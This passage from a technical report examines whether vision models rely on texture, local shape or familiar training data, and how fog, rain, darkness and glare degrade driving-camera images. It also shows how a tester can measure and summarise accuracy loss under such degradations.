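| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28 per cent when local shape was lost. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict result may have reflected this dependence. The same design did much better with modern training, so the weakness is not built into it.

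The network probably depends more on texture, relative to local shape, than the table shows. The bilateral filter left about half of the texture in place, while cutting the image into 36 tiles and shuffling them removed most of the shape and added distracting tile borders.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the comparison fairer by matching the amount of damage. They described each picture with hand-written filters, without a neural network, and computed how well the 16 categories separate:

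J = spread between categories / spread within categories

damage = 1 − J of the degraded pictures / J of the clean pictures

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues then compared Gaussian blur, meant to remove texture, with grid distortion, which warps the picture smoothly and was meant to disrupt shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. The researchers conclude that the networks depend more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert's result.

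The result may have reversed because Jiang and colleagues changed the operations, not because they matched the damage. They replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur and the shuffled tiles with a smooth warp. At one ordinary setting, before any matching, four of the five networks kept less accuracy under blur than under the warp. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64 per cent under blur and 72 per cent under the warp. Since Gaussian blur softens contours as well as texture, the result could also come from the networks' dependence on fine contours. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not perfectly isolate shape from texture.

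Silhouettes allow a cleaner test of local shape because they contain no texture. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, gave 40 black silhouettes to VGG-19. Its top five labels included the right one for half of them, 13 of the 20 man-made objects but only 7 of the 20 animals. Local shape could explain the difference, since the head of a hammer is distinctive, whereas many animals have similar legs and backs. A simplified bear drawn mostly with straight lines got labels such as "warplane" and "stretcher".

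Baker and colleagues then rearranged the parts of six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local contours. The network still had the right label among its top five guesses for five of the six. People who saw the pictures for one second named only 23 per cent of the rearranged objects, compared with 97 per cent of intact ones. When the researchers gave the original outlines a sawtooth edge, which kept the overall shape but destroyed the local contours, the network failed and people had no difficulty.

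This is strong evidence that the local contours mattered more to VGG-19, but it comes from only six pictures and an old network. The network's average score for the right label was 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes than for the rearranged ones, so the arrangement of the parts, or the new edges created by rearranging them, made some difference. Baker and colleagues' claim that such networks have no access to global shape is stronger than this result supports.

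### Distribution shift

The colour of a silhouette affects a network's answer even when the outline stays the same. VGG-19 recognised 20 of Baker's 40 silhouettes in black on white, but only 7 in white on black and 9 in red on white. All three versions have the same shapes and no texture, so neither texture reliance nor local shape can explain the difference. Baker and colleagues suggest that black figures look more like photographs of objects against a bright light, which the network may have seen in training. Kihara and colleagues' ResNet-34 may also have scored lower on silhouettes because the pictures were white on black.

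The flat colour that fills a shape also affects how a network labels it. The network labelled a black cannon correctly, but "fire engine" was among its top five labels for the same cannon in red. A silhouette test can therefore measure a network's response to a large black or white surface as well as its use of outlines.

The most direct way to test distribution shift is to train otherwise similar models on different pictures. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues did this with CLIP for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They trained one model on 57 million pictures that a filter had identified as photographs, and another on 57 million drawn at random from the same web collection, LAION. The random set included sketches, paintings and other images with flat or simplified textures, which the researchers call renditions.

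| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When trained without renditions such as sketches and clip art, the model lost more than half its accuracy on them but did slightly better on photographs. The gap was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures. Renditions make up an estimated 8 to 14 per cent of the web collection but only 0.4 to 1.2 per cent of ImageNet's training set, so ImageNet classifiers are trained on few pictures without ordinary texture. The test sets included no separate set of silhouettes, so the size of the effect for silhouettes is unknown.

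This experiment does not rule out reliance on texture. A model trained only on photographs can learn to rely on texture because it is nearly always there, and this reliance can make the model fail on drawings. In that case, distribution shift and texture reliance describe the same failure, since the model learned to rely on texture from the pictures it was trained on.

Training pictures also affect what a good result on a blur test means. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web collections already contain blurred and noisy pictures, so a model trained on them may do well on the test without being able to handle unfamiliar damage. To test this, they designed six artificial distortions that should be rare on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Accuracy varied much more between models on these distortions than on the familiar kinds of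 damage. Even so, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, so training on the same damage cannot fully explain their success.

For driving, the equivalent concern is fog. *DriveDiTFit* (2024) reports that 0.1 per cent of BDD100K, a public collection of driving pictures, is foggy, 6.9 per cent is rainy and 40.4 per cent was taken at night. It lists no fog for nuScenes and Waymo Open, two other widely used collections. Specialised collections are small. ACDC has about 1,000 fog images and Foggy Driving has 101, according to *FogDrive* (2026). If distribution shift explains these failures, a detector trained on BDD100K should therefore have more trouble with fog than with darkness when the two hide equal amounts of information. Carmakers' private collections may contain more fog.

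### Which explanation predicts which failure

The three explanations make similar predictions for the standard tests.

| | Blur | Grayscale | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture reliance | Large loss, starting at mild blur | Small loss | Large loss |
| Reliance on local shape | Large loss once the blur is as wide as the parts | Small loss, unless edges vanish | Smaller loss for objects with distinctive parts on their outline |
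| Distribution shift | Loss depends on how much blur was in the training set | Small loss, because grey photographs are common | Large loss, unless the training set had similar pictures |

All three explanations predict that grayscale will do little harm and silhouettes a great deal. The older classifiers showed this pattern, so it cannot distinguish between the explanations on its own. The blur tests are more informative if they cover many widths, because accuracy should drop at narrower widths if models rely on texture and at wider ones if they rely on local shape. The two drops may overlap, since fine surface patterns and the contours of small parts can be the same size.

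None of the three explains a large loss under grayscale. The simplest explanation is that colour distinguished the labels, as with the two breeds of setter. How much colour matters depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on medical images and on aerial and satellite pictures. Grayscale caused the largest loss on most of the medical datasets, while the aerial and satellite classifiers depended most on texture. ImageNet results are therefore weak evidence of which cues a traffic-light detector uses.

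### What accuracy alone can show about causes

High accuracy does not show how a model reached its answers. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones. It was right 99.95 per cent of the time on new pictures of the same kind, while people scored about 88 per cent. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the width or colour of the lines, which suggests that it was not joining the line segments into a whole, as people are thought to do.

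Funke and colleagues then trained a BagNet that could use only squares of 33 by 33 pixels. It still got nearly 90 per cent right, mainly by finding the loose end of a short line, a sign that the outline was open. This showed that the task did not require global shape, but not that the ResNet-50 relied on the same cue. Further tests suggested that the ResNet-50 did not, because it could handle pictures on which the BagNet failed.

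Low accuracy is just as hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues describe a "latency problem", in which a network may contain usable information about shape that other cues override. For example, a network that misclassifies an image of a cat with elephant skin may still have detected the cat's shape.

An outside tester can still narrow down the causes by changing one property at a time. If people recognise the degraded pictures and the model does not, the pictures still contain enough information to identify the object. If a model recognises black silhouettes but not white ones, the outline cannot be the reason it fails. If shuffling small tiles of an image lowers accuracy much more than shuffling large ones, local shape probably matters, although the tester should check the effect of the tile borders separately.

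Distribution shift is much harder to separate from reliance on a particular cue when the tester did not train the model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could separate them only in part, even though they controlled the training set. Someone testing a finished car usually does not know which images its detector was trained on or how many of them showed fog. If the car misses pedestrians in fog whom a human driver can see, the tester can report the distance and fog density at which this happens, but cannot tell from those misses whether the cause was reliance on texture, reliance on local shape or a lack of foggy training images.

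## How fog, rain and darkness degrade a camera image

Fog density and distance determine how much of a pedestrian's contrast reaches the camera, and in daytime a short formula relates the three. A tester can report both figures when a car misses a pedestrian. Rain and darkness are harder to simulate because each changes the image in several ways at once, and some of these changes depend on the lens and exposure time as much as on the weather.

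### Fog

Fog consists of water droplets that scatter light. Droplets between a pedestrian and the camera scatter some of the pedestrian's light aside, so that it never arrives. They also scatter daylight into the camera from all along the line of sight, and this extra light, the airlight, makes the picture paler. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, use the standard formula for the two effects to add fog to clear photographs:

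I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−β · d)

Here I is the brightness that the camera records at a pixel, J is the brightness it would record in clear air, and A is the brightness of the airlight, roughly that of the fog at the horizon. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls as the distance d increases, and it falls faster in thick fog, where the extinction coefficient β is larger.

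Subtracting A from both sides gives I − A = (J − A) · t, so an object's contrast against the horizon shrinks by the factor t. This is Koschmieder's law, which dates from 1924 according to the World Meteorological Organization's guide *Measurement of Visibility*. Visibility distance is the distance at which t falls to 5 per cent. Solving exp(−β · d) = 0.05 gives β ≈ 2.996 / d, where d is the visibility distance. By definition, fog has a visibility distance below 1 kilometre.

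Airlight causes the loss of contrast. If fog only blocked light, everything at a given distance would darken by the same factor, and a longer exposure would restore the picture. Airlight also washes out colour, because fog scatters all visible wavelengths about equally and so adds the same amount of light to red, green and blue. Suppose the red car and the green hedge from the earlier grayscale example stand in fog with a visibility distance of 100 metres and an airlight of 200 in each channel.

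| Distance | Contrast left | Car paint (red, green, blue) | Hedge (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 200, 30, 30 | 30, 80, 30 |
| 50 m | 22% | 200, 162, 162 | 162, 173, 162 |
| 100 m | 5% | 200, 192, 192 | 192, 194, 192 |

At 50 metres the car is pink and the hedge is greenish grey, and at 100 metres both are nearly the colour of the fog. The numbers are only illustrative, because the formula applies to amounts of light, and pixel values in an ordinary image file are not proportional to light.

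A car at 100 km/h travels 27.8 metres per second. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, it covers 41.7 metres before the brakes act, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 27.8² / (2 × 6) = 64.3 metres, for a total of about 106 metres. At that distance, the same fog leaves about 4 per cent of the contrast. An automated system that reacted in half a second would need 78 metres to stop, and about 10 per cent of the contrast is left at that distance.

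Whether 4 per cent is enough depends on the object and the camera. If the airlight has a brightness of 200 out of 255, a black coat at 106 metres would be about 8 levels darker than the fog behind it. Folds in the cloth that differ by 10 levels in clear air would differ by less than half a level, and rounding would mostly erase them. A distant pedestrian in daytime fog therefore looks more like a faint silhouette than a blurred photograph. The formula contains no blur, so Gaussian blur is a poor stand-in for this kind of fog.

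Software can increase the remaining contrast, but this also amplifies the camera's noise. In *SynFog*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2024) did this to a real foggy photograph and found more noise where the fog was thicker.

Visibility distance also overstates how far away lower-contrast objects can be seen, because it assumes a black object against the horizon sky. When the visibility distance is 100 metres, the contrast of a coat that starts with half the contrast of a black object falls to 5 per cent at 77 metres. With the same reaction time and braking, the car would have to slow to about 82 km/h to stop within 77 metres.

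To apply the formula to a clear photograph, a tester must know how far away everything in it is. Sakaridis and colleagues computed distances from pairs of pictures taken side by side, and filled the gaps by treating each small patch of similar colour as a flat surface. Xie and colleagues object that errors in such distance maps leave holes and sudden jumps in the fog. They instead rendered 500 artificial street scenes with visibility distances of 600, 300 and 150 metres. At 106 metres, these settings leave 59, 35 and 12 per cent of the contrast. Even the thickest of these fogs is much thinner than the one in the stopping example.

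Many fog tests ignore distance. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C, draws fog with an algorithm that makes random cloud patterns. The driving test in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, October 2026) also blends each picture with a random pattern, at an opacity between 0.4 and 0.8, which leaves 20 to 60 per cent of the contrast everywhere in the picture. In real fog with a visibility distance of 100 metres, objects keep 60 per cent of their contrast at 17 metres and 20 per cent at 54. The overlay therefore fogs the kerb beside the car far too heavily, and even its strongest setting fogs a pedestrian at the stopping distance less than the real fog would. Dark parts of the pattern also darken the road, whereas airlight would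 lighten it.

The formula also fails at night, because it assumes the same airlight everywhere, which Sakaridis and colleagues consider generally valid only by day. Street lamps and headlamps light the fog unevenly, and fog, mist and rain all create glows around lamps. *Shedding Light on the Weather* (Narasimhan and Nayar, 2003) models these glows in detail. Light from the car's own headlamps also crosses the fog twice, to the pedestrian and back. At 50 metres in fog with 100-metre visibility, only 5 per cent of that light gets through both ways, whereas 22 per cent of the daylight that a pedestrian reflects reaches the camera.

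On a test track, fog density is easy to measure with a beam of light. If 74 per cent of the beam's power remains after 10 metres, β is 0.03 per metre and the visibility distance is 100 metres. Weather stations also report visibility distance, according to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*, but they measure only the air around their sensors, and fog on a road a few kilometres away may be much thicker.

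### Rain

Falling rain produces streaks and a faint mist, water collects on the glass in front of the camera, and the wet road becomes reflective. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, describe software they wrote to add a chosen amount of rain to clear photographs. Their work gives a sense of how much each effect matters.

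Most raindrops are too small or too far away to show up individually. With the camera of KITTI, a collection of driving pictures, and rain of 50 millimetres per hour, only 1.24 per cent of the drops covered a pixel or more. The rest act together like thin fog, with a transmission of

t = exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d)

where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and d the distance in kilometres. At 106 metres, this leaves 91 per cent of the contrast in rain of 5 millimetres per hour, 63 per cent at 50, and 32 per cent at 200, which Tremblay and colleagues class as a very heavy storm. Even that storm removes far less contrast than fog with a visibility distance of 100 metres. These are rough figures, because WMO advises more care with visibility distances in rain and snow than in fog.

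Drops close to the lens appear as streaks. Each drop acts as a wide-angle lens that gathers light from a field of about 165 degrees, so its brightness is close to the average of its surroundings. Streaks stand out against dark backgrounds and disappear against a bright sky. Their visibility also depends on the exposure time. A drop that crosses a pixel in 0.5 milliseconds of a 5-millisecond exposure hides the background for only a tenth of the time. A longer exposure dilutes each drop further but catches more drops, so visibility falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the exposure time. Measurements from Columbia University confirm this between 8 and 125 milliseconds, a range over which streaks become about four times less visible. Garg and Nayar point out in *When Does a Camera See Rain?* that a suitable exposure time and depth of field can reduce or even remove visible rain,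 so the same shower can look quite different to the cameras in two cars.

Real driving images suggest that rain streaks may matter less than water on the lens. Tremblay and colleagues checked the rain labels in nuScenes against a weather database and kept 6,028 rainy images. These showed dark scenes, heavy cloud and out-of-focus drops on the lens, but no visible falling rain. Adding only streaks to clear images would therefore test for an effect that this camera hardly recorded.

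A raindrop on the glass blurs one part of the image and leaves the rest sharp. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 50 metres away is 68 pixels high, so a drop that blurs a patch 100 pixels across can hide the whole person. The blur also persists from one image to the next. According to *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driver-assistance systems, drops build up on the lens and drift under gravity and airflow, which an overlay on the whole image cannot reproduce. Its software gives each drop a position, size and speed, and carries them over between images so that the drops don't flicker. A tracker that can bridge two or three missed detections may fail if the same drop covers a pedestrian for a second.

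Simpler simulations of drops on a lens preserve different parts of the effect. Mammen and colleagues place two to four ellipses at random and blur strongly inside them, which reproduces the local loss of detail but includes no movement. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) describes a filter that smears the whole image in one direction and then adds drops, which is more like a film of water. This filter degrades the rest of the scene too much to represent a lens with a few separate drops.

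None of the standard degradations represents wet roads well. Wet roads reflect headlamps and brake lamps, so the lights appear a second time below their sources, and low sun on wet asphalt can hide lane markings. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) lists this sun reflection among the recorded kinds of glare. The physical model of Tremblay and colleagues leaves out wetness and reflections. They also trained a neural network to turn clear pictures into rainy ones. It rendered wet roads convincingly but sometimes added false reflections, such as a pole's reflection in the middle of a street where no pole stood.

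In their survey, 67 people rated how realistic the rain looked. On a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs averaged 0.77, the network's pictures 0.68, the physical model's 0.44 and pictures made by combining both methods 0.52. The network gives no control over the amount of rain, so a tester who wants to plot accuracy against rainfall has to accept less realistic pictures.

Sprinklers on a test track actually wet the road and the glass, but the amount of rain is hard to quantify. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that one fixed gauge cannot capture what a moving car meets, because rainfall varies along the path and the size and speed of the drops also affect the sensors. A track report that gives a single rainfall figure should include the gauge's location.

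### Darkness

Light arrives in separate photons, and the number that reaches a pixel during an exposure varies at random. If the average is N, the typical variation is √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N / √N = √N. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a ratio of 100, or a random error of 1 per cent. With a hundredth of the light, the ratio is 10 and the error is 10 per cent. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) uses this calculation as the best case, in which the sensor catches every photon and its electronics add no noise.

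Car cameras do worse than the best case. *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) reports that noise can dominate an image in low light, and examines how electrical noise on a sensor's power supply affects the image. One result is row noise, which, unlike photon noise, affects whole rows of pixels together.

Noise removes fine detail first. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels collects 100 times as many photons as a single pixel, so averaging over it improves the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold. A large uniform shape such as a van therefore remains easy to find after its surface pattern has vanished. Noise-reduction software uses this effect by averaging neighbouring pixels, which also blurs the picture.

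Darkening a daytime photograph in software imitates night poorly, because dividing all the pixel values by 100 also divides the noise by 100. Apart from rounding errors, the picture keeps its daytime signal-to-noise ratio. A better method converts each value into a small photon count, replaces that count with a random draw from a Poisson distribution with that mean, and scales the result back up. The shot noise in ImageNet-C imitates this randomness but doesn't darken the image.

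Colour suffers more than brightness because it depends on small differences between channels. Suppose a dim red coat sends 100 photons to the red channel and 80 to the green, and the background sends half as many to each. The coat and the background differ by 90 photons in total, about 5.5 times the random error of that difference. The coat's red and green counts differ by only 20 photons, about 1.5 times the random error of that difference. The camera can still separate the coat from the background, but a single pixel hardly shows that the coat is red. Lamps keep their colour because they emit their own light, although an overexposed brake lamp can turn white in the middle.

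A camera can collect more light by keeping its shutter open for longer, but then anything that moves leaves a smear. Raising the sensor's gain instead brightens the picture without helping, because the gain multiplies the noise along with the signal, as *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) explains. When the car turns, the length of the smear in pixels is

smear = focal length in pixels × turning rate × exposure time

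If a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, turns at 0.3 radians per second (17 degrees per second, as on a bend of 33 metres' radius at 36 km/h) and exposes for 20 milliseconds, the image smears by 2,000 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 12 pixels. A leg 15 centimetres wide and 50 metres away covers 6 pixels, so the smear is twice as wide as the leg. Halving the exposure would halve the smear but lower the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 1.4.

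The amount of smear depends on the camera. The nuScenes front camera has a 70-degree field of view across 1,600 pixels, according to *nuScenes Revisited* (2025), which implies a focal length of about 1,140 pixels. Scale's *nuScenes by Motional* gives a maximum exposure of 20 milliseconds, so the same bend would smear its pictures by at most 7 pixels. Mammen and colleagues, who used questions about nuScenes pictures in one of their four tests, apply horizontal smears of 15 to 34 pixels. This camera would have to rotate at 38 to 85 degrees per second to produce those by turning, which is faster than cars normally corner. A car crossing 10 metres ahead at 54 km/h would leave a 34-pixel smear, but the buildings behind it would stay sharp.

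Driving straight ahead blurs near objects much more than distant ones. At 100 km/h, with the 2,000-pixel camera and a 20-millisecond exposure, a road sign 3 metres to the side smears by 35 pixels when it is 10 metres ahead and by less than half a pixel when it is 100 metres ahead. A filter that smears the whole picture equally can't reproduce this difference. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) simulates the blur more closely by using each pixel's distance to shift the scene along a camera path, then combining the shifted views.

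Headlamps can also turn a pedestrian into a near-silhouette, when the pedestrian stands between the camera and an oncoming car and is lit from behind. If the camera sets its exposure so that the bright background reaches 250 of 255 levels, a coat that reflects a hundredth as much light is recorded at level 2 or 3. Differences of 20 per cent within the coat are smaller than one level, so its texture and inner contours are lost. The image resembles the black silhouettes that the older classifiers handled badly, but the background remains visible, and glare from the lamps may hide parts of the outline. Cameras that combine a long and a short exposure lose less detail.

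Night images also contain cues that daytime images lack, such as headlamp reflections on guardrails. Ohnemus, Ewecker and colleagues (2020), in *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night*, recorded 59,746 grayscale images on rural roads and labelled the headlamps and their reflections. Human drivers use such reflections to anticipate a car they can't see yet. Darkening daytime photographs and adding noise would not produce these cues, so a test built that way could underrate a system that has learned to use them.

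### Sun glare

*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) distinguishes direct from indirect glare. In direct glare, a low sun shines into the lens, and light scattered inside the camera lands on other parts of the picture. Like airlight, this extra light lowers contrast, but the amount depends on the sun's angle rather than the object's distance. If it adds 100 units to each of two surfaces with brightnesses of 50 and 100, the brighter one goes from twice as bright as the other to 1.3 times as bright.

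In indirect glare, the road surface reflects so much sunlight that it appears overexposed in the image. A pixel cannot record anything brighter than 255, so the asphalt and the white line painted on it can end up with the same value. No later processing can then separate them, whereas fog leaves at least a small difference to amplify. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) also lists oncoming headlights and reflections from snow and ice as causes of glare.

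According to *Robust Glare Detection* (2021), the appearance of glare varies with the camera, its shutter speed and its exposure level. If a camera shortens its exposure because of bright sun, a pedestrian in the shade will look darker. Simple simulated glare doesn't reproduce these effects. Mammen and colleagues add a bright spot with soft edges at a random place in the image. At their strongest setting, everything within 270 pixels of the spot's centre turns completely white, while the corners of the image hardly change. The white area covers about 16 per cent of a nuScenes image if it lies fully inside the frame. The spot can also appear where the sun could not be, such as on the side of a lorry.

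### Choosing a laboratory degradation

The name of a software degradation is a poor guide to what it imitates. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared each model's score on real fog, rain, snow and night pictures from the ACDC dataset with its score on clear pictures degraded by the fifteen ImageNet-C operations at the middle severity. A correlation of 1 between the two scores would mean that the software version perfectly predicts which models do better in real conditions, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict this.

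Averaged over all the operations, the correlation was 0.759. It was 0.867 for software snow against real snow, but only 0.349 for software fog against real fog and 0.270 for changed brightness against real night. The frost operation, which lays a partly transparent photograph of frost over the picture, correlated better with real fog, at 0.680. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic degradations are a reliable proxy overall. That may hold for ranking models, but a high correlation does not show that a model loses the same amount of accuracy under synthetic and real degradation, and someone judging a particular car needs to know that amount.

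Driving systems also use sequences of pictures, so simulated degradations have to change realistically from one image to the next. *RobustSpring* (2025) describes versions of twenty degradations for video from paired cameras. Its frost changes smoothly over time and differs between the left and right lens, and its fog, rain and snow have positions in the three-dimensional scene. Its noise is random in every image, as photon noise is. Drawing a new fog pattern or new lens drops for every image creates a flicker that real weather lacks.

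Testers who can obtain the camera's own images can measure its noise and blur instead of guessing. A standard from IEEE (2024), an engineers' association, gives objective methods for testing the image quality of automotive cameras. Testers without the camera's images can still use the arithmetic above to get plausible severities for the degradations in the table.

| Road condition | Nearest laboratory degradation | Where the match fails |
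|---|---|---|
| Fog by day | Fog formula with a distance for every pixel; failing that, reduced contrast | Contrast loss grows with distance, so a flat overlay fogs near objects too much and far ones too little |
| Fog at night | Fog formula plus glows around lamps | Airlight is uneven, and the car's own light crosses the fog twice |
| Falling rain | Thin fog plus streaks | Streaks depend on exposure time and may not show at all |
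| Drops on the lens or windscreen | Spatter, or a few strongly blurred patches | Drops are local, stay in place over many images and drift |
| Wet road | None of the standard ones | Reflections depend on the positions of lamps, objects and camera |
| Darkness | Darkening plus shot noise | Real nights add row noise, lamps and reflections |
| Faded colour at night | Grayscale | Lamps keep their colour, and noise remains |
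| Long exposure on a bend | Horizontal motion blur of f × turning rate × exposure time | Moving objects nearby smear by a different amount from the background |
| Long exposure at speed | Zoom blur | Only near objects smear |
| Person in front of headlamps | Black silhouette | The background stays, and glare can hide part of the outline |
| Low sun | Added bright spot with clipping at 255 | The camera's exposure changes the rest of the picture, and the sun's position is not random |

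## Measuring the loss from inputs and outputs alone

To measure how much accuracy a recognition model loses when images are degraded, a tester needs labelled images, software that degrades them by known amounts, and a way to send them to the model and record its outputs. The tester then plots accuracy against the severity of the degradation. Most of the work is in making that curve comparable with others and finding out how much of it is due to chance.

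### From labelled images to a curve

The tester first chooses the images and the list of labels. The images should resemble those the model will process in use, and the labels should be as specific as the decision that depends on them requires, because broad labels hide some losses. Fixing the selection rule before running any model on the images keeps the choice from favouring one model. Li and colleagues used 273 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 categories, after removing by hand any that also showed an object from another category.

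The severities chosen for each degradation should range from one that leaves accuracy almost intact to one that reduces it to guessing, or the curve will miss the range in which the model fails. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) applied the fog formula to 1,000 everyday photographs, using software to estimate the distance at every pixel, and halved the visibility seven times, from 250 metres to 1.95. Five small vision-language models had to name the object inside a red box. Accuracy fell from near its clean value to chance within a narrow band, and the half-way point lay between 12.1 and 15.9 metres, depending on the model. The five fog severities of ImageNet-C corresponded to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres and changed accuracy by no more than 5 points, so a tester who used only ImageNet-C would have concluded that fog hardly mattered.

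These distances need converting before they can be compared with a weather report. Fauzan and Surya define visibility by a contrast of 2 per cent, while weather reports use 5, so their figures must be multiplied by 2.996 / 3.912, or 0.77. The half-way points then become 9.3 to 12.2 metres. The typical distance in their photographs was only about 14 metres. Since the fog formula depends on the ratio of distance to visibility, a pedestrian 100 metres away would lose the same contrast in much thinner fog. Reporting the object's distance as a multiple of the visibility distance lets such results be applied at other distances, although a distant pedestrian also covers fewer pixels.

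Third, the tester has to decide how to combine an image classifier's scores for 1,000 narrow labels into scores for broad categories. The generalisation study by Geirhos and colleagues added the scores, while Li and colleagues averaged them. Suppose a classifier recognises nothing in an image and gives each label a score of 0.001. Adding gives "dog" the highest score, above 0.1, because it includes more than a hundred breeds, whereas averaging gives every category the same score. This may account for some of the answers in the generalisation study, where ResNet-152 mostly chose "dog" or "bird" under one kind of distortion. However, Geirhos and colleagues note that the uneven frequency of the categories does not fully explain such preferences.

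For a vision-language model, the format includes the wording of the question, the options and the rule for reading the answer. Saxena and colleagues kept all of these the same for clean and degraded pictures, and fixed the random numbers so that each picture received the same noise on every run. Fauzan and Surya drew their red box after adding the fog, so that its position stayed visible. They also chose the wrong options so that common categories appeared as wrong answers about as often as right ones. Always naming the most common category would have scored 29 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. They made several of these choices after finding flaws in their original design during a pilot with 200 images.

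Two control runs show how much of the score does not depend on the picture. In the first, the model gets the same question with a plain grey image. In the second, it gets a clean picture from a different question, which shows how it answers when the image is sharp but irrelevant.

The tester plots accuracy against severity and reports the severity at which accuracy falls to a stated level. Fauzan and Surya use the level halfway between accuracy on clean pictures and accuracy from guessing. If a model scores 90 per cent on clean pictures and guessing scores 25 per cent, that level is 57.5 per cent. Suppose accuracy is 75 per cent at a visibility of 15.6 metres and 45 per cent at 7.8 metres. The 57.5 per cent level is then (75 − 57.5) / (75 − 45), or 58 per cent, of the way down from 75 to 45. Because visibility halves at each step, accuracy reaches that level at 15.6 × 2^−0.58, or about 10.4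 metres.

A half-way point is convenient for comparing models, but someone judging a car will usually care about a fixed level, such as the fog in which the detector still finds 95 per cent of pedestrians. Accuracy may not fall steadily as severity rises, so the tester should scan from mild to severe and record where it first drops below that level. For an object detector, the tester should also count false alarms at each severity, because a detector that reports pedestrians everywhere misses none.

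### Reducing the curve to one number

The simplest summary is relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. The ResNet-34 that Kihara and colleagues tested was right on 73.9 per cent of the originals, 62.5 per cent of grayscale copies and 3.3 per cent of silhouettes, so its relative accuracy was 84.6 per cent on grayscale copies and 4.5 per cent on silhouettes. Correcting for chance hardly changes these figures, because a random guess among 1,000 labels is right only 0.1 per cent of the time.

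The corruption error that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced with ImageNet-C divides a model's errors, summed over the five severities, by AlexNet's. The mean corruption error is its average over all fifteen kinds of damage. The weakness of both is that a model can score well simply by being accurate on clean images. Suppose a model makes 20 per cent errors on clean images and 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent at the five severities, a sum of 250. AlexNet makes 43.5 per cent errors on clean images, and suppose that it makes 55, 65, 75, 80 and 85 per cent here, a sum of 360. The corruption error is 250 / 360, or 69 per cent, which looks like a large improvement. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error at each severity:

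(250 − 5 × 20) / (360 − 5 × 43.5) = 150 / 142.5 = 105 per cent

By this measure, the model loses slightly more than AlexNet does. Real networks showed the same pattern. The mean corruption error fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, while the relative mean corruption error suggested that robustness itself had declined.

The average also depends on which kinds of damage it includes. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that two kinds overlap when models that resist one tend to resist the other, so an average can count the same robustness twice. ImageNet-C has four kinds of blur and one kind of fog, which is an odd weighting for driving. The average also depends on the numbers used for AlexNet. According to *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), researchers have used slightly different image pipelines for ImageNet-C, so a mean corruption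 error is comparable only with others from the same pipeline.

An average can hide a few very large losses. Saxena and colleagues found that InternVL3.5-4B lost about 3.5 points on average over the 133 degraded settings of MMBench, but 30.5 points in the worst one. They therefore also report the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. For InternVL3.5-4B, this was 13 of 133.

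The relative corruption error of Saxena and colleagues has a different problem, because it divides each loss by the accuracy that the picture adds, which can be small. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, the picture added only 7.1 points, and the mean over all settings was −6.8 per cent, meaning that accuracy rose on average when the pictures were damaged. That is a gain of half a point on 532 questions, which is probably noise enlarged by the division.

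Response entropy, the generalisation study's measure of how evenly a model spreads its answers, has a short formula. If *p* is the share of answers that name a given category, then

H = −Σ p · log₂(p)

where the sum runs over all categories. With 16 categories, a model that answers "bottle" half the time and spreads its other answers evenly has an entropy of 2.95 bits. If "bottle" takes 90 per cent of the answers, the entropy is 0.86 bits. Raising 2 to the power of *H* gives the effective number of categories in use, about 7.7 in the former case and 1.8 in the latter. High entropy is no proof of recognition, since random guessing reaches the maximum of 4 bits. A small test also lowers the figure a little, by about 0.07 bits for a random guesser with 160 images.

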